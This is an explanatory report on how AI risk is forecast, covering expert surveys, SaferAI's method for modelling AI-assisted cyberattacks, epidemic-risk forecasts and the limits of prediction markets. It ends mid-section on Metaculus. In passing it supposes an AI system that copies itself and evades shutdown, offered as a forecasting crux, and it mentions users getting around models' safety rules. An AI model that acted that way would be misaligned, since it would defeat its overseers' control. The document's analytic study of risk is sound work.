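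A month later the panel considered the benefits under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Life expectancy in the United States would reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress, compared with 85 with slow progress. The experts therefore expect Americans to live ten years longer in the same scenario in which they see a 10% chance of catastrophe. By their estimates, a policy that slowed AI down would affect both the risk and the health gains.

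### The spread behind the median

The median does not change when the highest or lowest estimates become more extreme. If every expert above 2% multiplied their estimate by five, the panel's median would still be 2%.

Experts on the LEAP panel disagree widely on many questions. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. In 2025, for example, the experts disagreed about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had then solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

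Forecasts far from the median can turn out to be more accurate than the median itself. In late 2025 the panel forecast AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

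For catastrophic risk, the best illustration comes from outside the panel, in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The lower half of the answers cannot average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27%. A large minority of these researchers therefore gave a number several times the 5% that newspapers quote.

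A government that regards every expert as equally likely to be right would naturally use the mean, which here is three times the median. But a few people who casually answer 90% can pull the mean up. Murphy and colleagues point out that research on combining forecasts finds that the simple median does quite well across many settings. That is harder to establish for events with a chance of a few percent, because so few of them happen.

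Summaries lose nuance as well as the spread of forecasts. When the institute published Wave 5, Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the short post left out nuance found in the full report.

### Asking the same people again

A standing panel can show whether people have changed their minds. Good Judgment's review could not do this cleanly because its membership changed. In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), LEAP repeated a question from its first wave about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

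The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's answers hardly changed. Among participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. A survey of new respondents would have found the same small rise in the average but could not have shown that some people's answers rose while others' fell. People who stay on a panel for nine months may differ from those who leave. The number of experts completing each survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by only 4%.

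Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional (one better than 90% of their colleagues) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median expert's date, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's numbers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only later in the 2050s.

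The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. The definitions and many of the forecasters differ, so the 23-year gap only roughly measures how far opinion has shifted.

The panel may have trouble keeping up with AI progress. Its members forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast in each of the three groups was between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

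### Surveys that ask once

AI Impacts has contacted far more people than LEAP, but without a standing panel. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it defined experts as researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those it contacted replied, twice LEAP's rate, but the pool included few economists or policy specialists. AI Impacts paid respondents for taking part, not for accuracy, and many of its questions lacked the detailed resolution criteria that LEAP tries to write for every question.

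Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of such surveys. Sarma and colleagues compare two of the 2023 questions. Researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when all human labor would be fully automated. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that adoption alone takes 69 years. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

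The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. Many commentators concluded that AI researchers had changed their minds, and many researchers probably had, since ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. But AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two conferences to six and quadrupled the number of respondents, so some of the change may be due to a different mix of respondents.

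The 2023 results are now dated, though people still quote them as what AI researchers believe. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### Does it matter who counts as an expert?

The answers depend heavily on how people entered the sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another self-selected group, mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the group gave more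 than a 10% chance that AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Neither group is a cross-section of its field, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take part.

Professional background makes much less difference. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found the same in their study of AI's economic effects, which surveyed AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters, the public and academic economists. They chose the economists from top-100 departments, speakers at AI conferences and people who publish on AI. Disagreement within each group was much larger than the gaps between groups. This is a reason for a government to worry more about which economists agree to take part than about whether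 it has invited enough of them.

Their study goes further than LEAP in examining why experts disagree. On average, economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, but most still expected growth close to its recent trend. Under the rapid scenario, they forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55%. (LEAP's broader panel forecast 5% growth in answer to a similar question about advanced economies.) Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less of it was about how soon such AI would arrive.

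The economists' forecasts were fairly tightly clustered, but the range widened once they assumed rapid progress. If they had differed largely over timing, as Karger concluded the two sides did in the adversarial collaboration on extinction, that assumption should have brought their forecasts together.

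## How is expert judgment turned into a risk estimate for one kind of harm?

The LEAP panel's 2% covers every way AI might kill a tenth of humanity, and the number alone does not show which ways the experts had in mind. In quantitative risk modelling, the modeller takes a single harm, such as criminals using AI to extort money from small companies, splits it into quantities that people can estimate separately, and multiplies the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which calculated the chance of a catastrophic failure from the chances of many smaller ones.

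SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has produced one of the leading methods for estimating AI risk from expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the method's six steps and tries them on cyberattacks. The researchers would like regulators to be able to set limits for AI as they do for aircraft. American rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and regulators need a risk estimate to check whether a limit like that is met.

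### Four numbers multiplied together

Murray and colleagues estimate the risk from a type of cyberattack using four factors: how many groups carry it out, how many attempts each group makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

In an invented example, 10 criminal groups each make 2 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 2 × 0.05 × $20 million = $20 million a year. If experts judge that AI would let each group make 3 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, the expected damage rises to 10 × 3 × 0.10 × $20 million = $60 million a year. Researchers call the extra $40 million the uplift from AI. The extra attempts alone would add $10 million and the higher success rate alone would add $20 million. The remaining $10 million arises because the extra attempts also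 succeed more often.

Because the model multiplies its factors, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the experts put the success rate with AI at 10% and the true rate is 15%, the estimate should have been $90 million instead of $60 million. If they also put the damage at $20 million when it is really $30 million, the estimate should have been $135 million, more than twice theirs, even though neither error looks large.

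The average also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. In this example, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 64% to 96% if attempts are independent. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $20 billion disaster also averages $20 million a year, but a government would prepare for it quite differently.

### Choosing the attack and the starting point

The first step is to pick scenarios. In the companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started with 560 combinations of attacker type (from hobbyists to the most capable states), target type and attack method. They removed the implausible ones and favoured those that had often happened before, ending up with nine. This favours familiar attacks over any that AI might make possible for the first time, which Murray and colleagues think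 is acceptable when looking only a year ahead.

The second step divides the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and then gaining control of it. Where an attacker must pass every stage, the model multiplies the probabilities. Where there are several routes to the same goal, it calculates the chance that at least one works. Using more stages makes each judgment easier and each stage simpler to match to a test of AI ability. But experts who estimate small pieces may each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure may not describe any single attack. Small errors also build up when the probabilities are multiplied. Five stages at 55% each give the 5% in the example. If the experts put every stage a tenth too high, at 60.5%, the success rate rises to 8% and the $20 million becomes $32 million.

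In the third step, the team estimates the baseline, the risk without AI, from incident reports, statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. To test the review, the team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had changed, with the reasons rewritten to match. He objected to all three, but this is weak evidence because he was the only reviewer and had been warned that some values might be false. He replied that a stage they had cut from 90% to 25% would not be much of an obstacle, but when they had raised another from 70% to 90%, he said only that the estimates "feel a little high". A check like this may catch large errors but miss small ones that add up across stages.

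### From a test score to a probability

The fourth step is to choose a measurable sign of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI. Trials that compare people with and without AI give better evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model. For cyberattacks, the team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked the tasks by difficulty, and selected about five that run from easy to hard.

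The fifth step links those tasks to the factors in the model. For each task, the experts imagine an AI system that can reliably do it, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but can't reliably do anything harder. They then estimate a factor, such as the probability that a criminal group with that system would get through a given stage. The researchers fill in the values between these estimates.

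To continue the invented example, suppose the panel estimates that attacks would succeed 5% of the time with a system that can do only the easiest task, 7% with one that can do the middle task, and 10% with one that can do the hardest. When a company releases a new model, anyone can test it on these tasks and find the matching estimate without consulting the experts again.

These estimates depend on experts inferring what would happen in a real crime from how a model performs on a controlled test. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts, who generally regarded benchmarks as better evidence that an ability exists than of how likely or harmful its use would be. A test also stops distinguishing strong systems from much stronger ones once models can do every task, and someone then has to choose harder tasks and consult a panel again.

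### How the experts answer

For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It descends from the Delphi method of repeated rounds, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper. Each expert first studies the material and answers alone, with written reasons. The organizers then lead a discussion of the points on which the experts differ most. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate, and the organizers combine the second estimates. The experts do not have to reach a consensus or change their minds.

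For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says, from 50% to 100%, how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The confidence rating is needed because people mean different things by "plausible". If two experts both say 5% to 20%, but one is 60% confident and the other 90%, the researchers give the first expert's estimate a wider spread to reflect the greater uncertainty. The protocol is designed to reduce overconfidence, though experts in the cyber study still varied greatly in how sure they were of their own ranges.

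A risk model with 20 factors, five levels of AI ability and two rounds would need 800 answers from each expert. The researchers reduce this number by leaving out factors that AI could hardly change, such as stages at which attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time, but one model can still take up to a month of part-time work. A panel of nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one of the nine cyber models. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, and one human reviewed them.

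A Delphi study can cover many more kinds of harm if it does not split each one into parts. In Noetel's study, 272 experts from 37 countries directly estimated how severe the harm from 24 types of AI risk would be over five years. But someone who disagrees with one of those estimates has no individual stage or factor to dispute.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

In the sixth step, the researchers turn each set of four answers into a probability curve. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the curve's average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve, chosen to fit the expert's range and confidence. If the best guess for damage is $20 million and the ends are $5 million and $95 million, the average is $30 million, because the curve extends much further above the best guess than below it. In the invented example,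 that alone would raise the baseline from $20 million to $30 million a year without any change in the best guesses.

A computer then draws one value at random from each curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers use the resulting distribution to estimate how likely damage is to exceed a given amount in a year.

On each draw, the computer uses the curves of a single expert. Suppose Dana thinks there are 10 groups with a 5% success rate, and Eli thinks there are 20 groups with a 10% success rate. If each group makes 2 attempts a year and each success causes $20 million of damage, Dana expects $20 million of damage a year and Eli expects $80 million, an average of $50 million. If the computer drew the number of groups and the success rate independently, half the draws would combine one expert's number with the other's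 rate, a view that neither holds, and the average would be $45 million. Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument had the same problem when someone multiplied the panel's medians.

The simulation still leaves out some uncertainty. The experts' ranges cover their doubt about the average attack, not how much attacks differ from one another, so it probably understates the total if a few attacks do enormous damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. Their model also does not link the number of attackers to the success rate, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals.

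In seven of the nine models in the cyber study, the AI systems of the time appeared to raise the risk above the baseline already. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. The human experts' estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which makes sense because a probability cannot exceed 100% but damage has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

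### Should the better experts count for more?

The simulation is equally likely to draw on any expert. In the 1990s Roger Cooke proposed an alternative, now known as the Classical Model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. As *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains, the experts first answer "seed" questions in their field, to which only the organizers know the answers. For each question, they usually give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

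On 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest. The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. Experts could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so an information score rewards narrow ones. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how the two scores combine into a weight for each expert. An expert whose ranges miss the true answer on eight of the 20 questions will have almost no influence, however eminent they are.

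The evidence for Cooke's method is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the comparison used the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights, so it doesn't show how well the weights work on new questions. Critics also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the organizers choose, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert may not do best by reporting honestly. The seed questions can also be related to one another. If all 20 concern last year's ransomware attacks, one unusual year could ruin a good expert's score.

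Neither SaferAI's models nor the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, which report medians, use Cooke's weights. The closest AI work, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), applies the weights to a panel of language models answering test questions, to get more answers right rather than to estimate risk. Good seed questions about AI-assisted crime would be hard to write because incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI.

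### The risk of an epidemic

Cybersecurity experts can start from decades of incident data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity has no comparable database of attacks, so its experts must reason about events that have not happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study of epidemic risk asked its panel to estimate, under different assumptions, the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It did not ask for an estimate of each stage leading to that outcome.

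Of the 46 experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, and to 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also made companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders, and AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' safety rules. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 22 generalist forecasters gave similar answers on how AI abilities would change the risk.

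Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The panel's 1.5% estimate may overstate the risk from this ability alone. People who thought the ability was years away may have imagined a world in which AI had also advanced surprisingly fast in other ways, and their 1.5% would then include the danger from those advances.

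A later survey gives that reading some support. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panel was different, so the comparison is rough. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

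The survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks, some with internet access alone and some with AI as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to finish the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

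The forecasters had also estimated the outbreak risk for different results of a future trial with newer AI models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, and 0.3% if AI gave no advantage. In their view, a fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only about double the risk. The risk may rise less because "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which helping novices would not obviously make more likely, and because a would-be attacker faces other obstacles too.

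Parry and colleagues also did something close to what Cooke recommends. They singled out the 15 people who did best on 12 questions about the trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. This is only a modest reason to suspect the full panel's figure was somewhat high, because predicting novices' laboratory results is a different skill from predicting epidemics.

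### Too few experts, and too little to check them against

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop on AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and some kinds of loss of control. Several of them, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so many of the limits they list come from people who build risk models. European rules already call for "state of the art" risk modelling by AI companies, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

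The most immediate limit is a shortage of qualified experts. The workshop's participants thought a meaningful estimate needs someone who knows both the harm and how AI is developing, and very few people do. Elicitation is also slow and expensive, needs an experienced facilitator, and works poorly when the experts have no data to start from. The participants wondered whether good generalist forecasters could fill some of the gaps, but doubted they could for very technical questions. The Active Site trial is mildly encouraging about using generalists. Superforecasters expected success rates of 8% and 16% in the two groups, much closer to the actual rates than the virologists' 30% and 40%, though with groups this small the differences could be partly luck.

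Adding more detail doesn't solve the problem, because most modellers treat the factors as independent, which they probably aren't. A system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45, and somebody would have to estimate the relationship in each pair. The participants feared that very detailed models would look more accurate than they are.

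No one can yet compare the final estimates with a record of AI catastrophes, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of a model against trials instead. Judging by the laboratory trial, a modeller who had used the forecasters' 27% for the step it tested would have made the final risk estimate about five times too high.

Since each model covers only a few scenarios, the participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds. Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound, so these estimates are poorly suited to that decision, but they may still help an official choose between safeguards. Two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still show that the same measure would reduce it most. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in a separate brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), where he argues that policymakers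 can use tools other than probabilities to express uncertainty when there is so little evidence.

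## What can prediction markets and forecasting platforms say about AI risk?

Risk modelling is short of qualified experts, but prediction markets and open forecasting platforms avoid that shortage by taking forecasts from anyone. On some subjects the results are very good. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a comparison of a small market at the University of Iowa with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. An AI catastrophe by 2050 is much harder for a market to forecast because it is unlikely and far away.

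### How a price becomes a probability

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. When one trader offers 30 cents for "yes" and another offers 70 cents for "no", the exchange holds the dollar and pays it to whoever turns out to be right. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on every "yes" bought at 30, so they keep buying and push the price up. The price stops moving when the money on the two sides balances, and people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

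In one standard model, a prediction market's price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by how much money each has. This weighting is reasonable if the rich traders got rich by forecasting well. Some of the traders are now AI forecasting programs. The founder of one told Alexander that it had made about $2 million on Kalshi.

Manifold works in a similar way but with play money. Metaculus users enter probabilities and can revise them at any time, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Users earn points, and sometimes prize money in tournaments. Some governments run similar internal platforms. Clients can also hire Metaculus's professional forecasters, so a Metaculus estimate can come from thousands of volunteers or from half a dozen professionals.

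| Platform | What users stake | The published number | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Dollars | Price of the last trade | The exchange |
| Polymarket | A cryptocurrency tied to the dollar | Midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell | Anyone may propose an outcome, and a vote settles disputes |
| Manifold | Play money | Market price | Usually the user who wrote the question |
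| Metaculus | Nothing | Median, weighted toward recent forecasts | The site's staff |

### Which AI questions bear on risk

Little of the money on prediction markets is spent on questions about AI. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed $23.7 billion of purchases made on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. Technology, of which AI is only a part, accounted for $260 million, or 1.1%, compared with 37% for sport.

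Much of the AI trading concerns company news, such as when OpenAI will release a product or which firm's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month. A release date is almost no evidence of how dangerous a model is. Questions about benchmarks are more useful, because models like SaferAI's use benchmark results to estimate harm. Officials can use forecasts about regulation to anticipate what other governments are likely to do, but not to judge whether those policies are right.

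The date of AGI bears on risk more directly, but it depends on how AGI is defined. The stricter of Metaculus's two best-known AGI questions requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long adversarial conversation test and assemble a model car. A system that did nearly all office work but couldn't assemble the car would fail, though it might still meet the LEAP panel's definition, which covers only non-physical tasks. The two dates therefore aren't interchangeable.

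Some of the best questions for a market would be the cruxes from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. One is whether, by 2030, METR will find an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown. That question is about risk, and traders would learn the answer in four years.

### A bet on 2050

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an exchange lists a contract on an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2050, and "yes" trades at 5 cents. A trader who agrees with the LEAP panel's 2% estimate should think this price too high and buy "no" instead. A "no" contract costs 95 cents and pays at most $1, so the trader would wait 24 years to gain 5 cents. In a savings account at 4% a year, the same 95 cents would grow to about $2.44.

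Buying "no" would beat the savings account only if it cost less than about 38 cents, which means a "yes" price above 62 cents. Buying "yes" would beat it only at a price below 0.8 cents. At any "yes" price in between, a trader who puts the probability at 2% would do better to leave the money in savings. If every trader held that estimate, none would have a financial reason to correct a "yes" price of 5 or even 50 cents.

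Even strong disagreement between traders would not sustain a market in long-term contracts. The two sides of a contract lock up $1 between them. If one trader is certain of catastrophe and the other is certain of safety, each expects to collect that $1, so their expected payouts total $2. In a savings account paying 4%, $1 grows to $2 in about 18 years. On any longer contract, at least one of the traders should therefore expect to do better with the savings account.

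Traders can sell early, but the next buyer faces the same problem. Some people trade for fun or to make a point, which may be why such contracts have prices at all. Kalshi lists one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before he dies or August 2099, whichever comes first. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, recorded the last trade at 11 cents in April 2026, when a "no" contract cost 90 cents. Someone sure that Musk will never go would make 10 cents when the contract settled, but 90 cents in an account paying 4% would earn that in under three years.

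Over shorter periods, locking up money distorts the price but still allows trading. On the METR question, the median skeptic gave a probability of 1% and the median concerned participant gave 25%. If savings paid 4% and a four-year $1 contract paid no interest, the skeptic would bet against it only if "yes" cost more than about 15 cents, and the concerned participant would buy "yes" at up to about 21 cents. They could trade only between those prices, which are much closer to the concerned participant's estimate than to the skeptic's.

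Maresca describes a 2012 model by Werner Antweiler in which this upward pull on small probabilities arises because buyers of "yes" and "no" tie up very different sums. Suppose "yes" trades at 5 cents and "no" at 95. A trader who thinks the chance is 8% expects a 60% return from "yes", while one who thinks it is 2% expects a 3% return from "no", although both estimates are three percentage points from the price. There is some support for the effect in real data. A 2013 study of more than 500,000 transactions on Intrade, an earlier exchange, found that markets overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones when the outcome was far off.

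*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months that year, "no" traded around 96 cents. The 4-cent discount is more simply explained as the return buyers wanted for waiting most of a year to be paid, about 4.2%, than as a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

Gebele and Matthes treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for delay. In a sample of Polymarket contracts where one side had looked nearly certain for at least a week, forecast error, measured by the Brier score, was 0.032 within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 more than 180 days before it. Correcting for the delay removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for near-certain prices to fall further short at longer horizons. It barely improved the Brier score, because most of the extra error at long range came from uncertainty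 about the outcome.

Prediction markets on human extinction have another problem, because nobody would be alive to collect on a "yes" bet. A "yes" contract is therefore worthless even to someone certain that humanity will die out, while "no" pays in every future where anyone survives to collect. If traders ignored the wait for payment, the price of "yes" should be near zero whatever they believed about the risk. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most traders alive, but they could collect only if the exchange and the banks were still working.

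### What interest on open positions changes

Both big exchanges now pay a return on money locked in bets, and Kalshi's scheme is much broader. Kalshi announced in October 2024 that it would pay 4.05% a year on open positions as well as cash. The rate fell to 3.25% by February 2026, and Kalshi lists it at 3.50% in December, for eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Kalshi can change the rate at any time.

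Polymarket offers 4% interest on only 13 listed events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. None of them concerns AI. Polymarket pays the interest from its own treasury and can change the rate.

Interest removes most of the penalty for waiting. If Kalshi listed the 2050 contract, kept paying 3.50% interest, and the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader who bought "no" at 95 cents would finish with about $2.22 if no catastrophe happened. The same 95 cents left as cash on Kalshi would grow to $2.17. The trader would therefore earn only 5 cents over 24 years for correcting the price, and would do better to invest elsewhere at 4%.

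Interest payments are too recent for anyone to have data from real markets on how much they help over long periods. Maresca instead simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders played by a language model. The event in each market had a true chance of either 5% or 95% and resolved in either four days or two years. Without interest, the average price error was 2.0 percentage points in the short markets and 2.8 in the long ones, and the share of their wealth that traders kept in the market fell from 75% to 17%. With interest, the error in the long markets was 2.1 points, and traders kept 62% of their wealth in the market.

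The simulated error from waiting was much smaller than the roughly 6 points that Antweiler's model predicts. But language models may not trade as people do, and two years is a twelfth of the wait until 2050. A 0.7-point error also matters more when the true figure is 2% than when it is 50%.

### Long shots

Gamblers have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar, although the uncertainty range includes zero. When they gave every market equal weight, the loss was 6 cents. When they grouped related markets and weighted each group equally, buyers of long shots gained 4 cents. The results for technology markets also depended on the weighting.

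Burgi, Deng and Whelan found that on Kalshi, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to produce long-shot bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers both exchanges, found that pricing errors depend on the combination of a market's subject and the time left until it resolves. An official therefore cannot adjust a 5-cent price on an AI disaster by subtracting a standard correction for long-shot bias, especially one estimated from football matches.

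### Ambiguous wording and thin markets

Traders bet on how a market will resolve under its rules, which may differ from the answer to its headline question. On Polymarket, a proposed outcome becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. If missing data or another problem makes an outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi divides the money between the two sides as it considers fair, according to its filing with its American regulator. Such cases may be rare for elections, but whether a blackout or an epidemic was "caused by AI" would be open to dispute. Traders who expect an ambiguous outcome will take that into account in the price at which they trade.

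An official who wants to know how much money backs a price can learn more from the amount held in that contract than from the platform's trading volume. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket had passed $2 billion in trading a week for eight weeks running. Some of this may have come from people trading back and forth in the hope that Polymarket would give free tokens to active users. That same month, *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B* (Chepkova, 2026) put the total money held in open bets across prediction markets at about $1 billion.

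A thinly traded market is easier to manipulate, and a contract on AI catastrophe would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to make the danger look larger or smaller. In a busy market on next week's election, other traders would profit by pushing the price back, but on a contract that resolves in 2050 they would have to lock up their money for decades to do so.

### Trading on inside knowledge

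Staff at AI companies know the answers to many of the short-term questions in advance. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. New accounts and good timing are suspicious, but they don't prove that insiders placed the bets.

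In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million in under two months. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes this as the first such case against an employee of a public company. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026.

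Inside knowledge can make a market's price more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the exchanges have courted insiders, arguing that they provide a "signal". But outsiders who expect to lose to insiders have less reason to trade, and an employee who can delay a product could bet on the delay. Inside knowledge matters little for a question about 2050, because no employee knows the answer.

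### Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute

Forecasting platforms don't lock up anyone's money, so Metaculus can ask about 2050 as easily as about next month, but its users still have to wait until 2050 to be scored on those questions. One way to avoid the wait is to pay or invite people to spend a short time on questions chosen to inform a decision. Metaculus tried this in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. Participants in their two-day workshop looked for the US policies and laboratory actions that would most reduce existential risk from AI that doesn't do what people intend.

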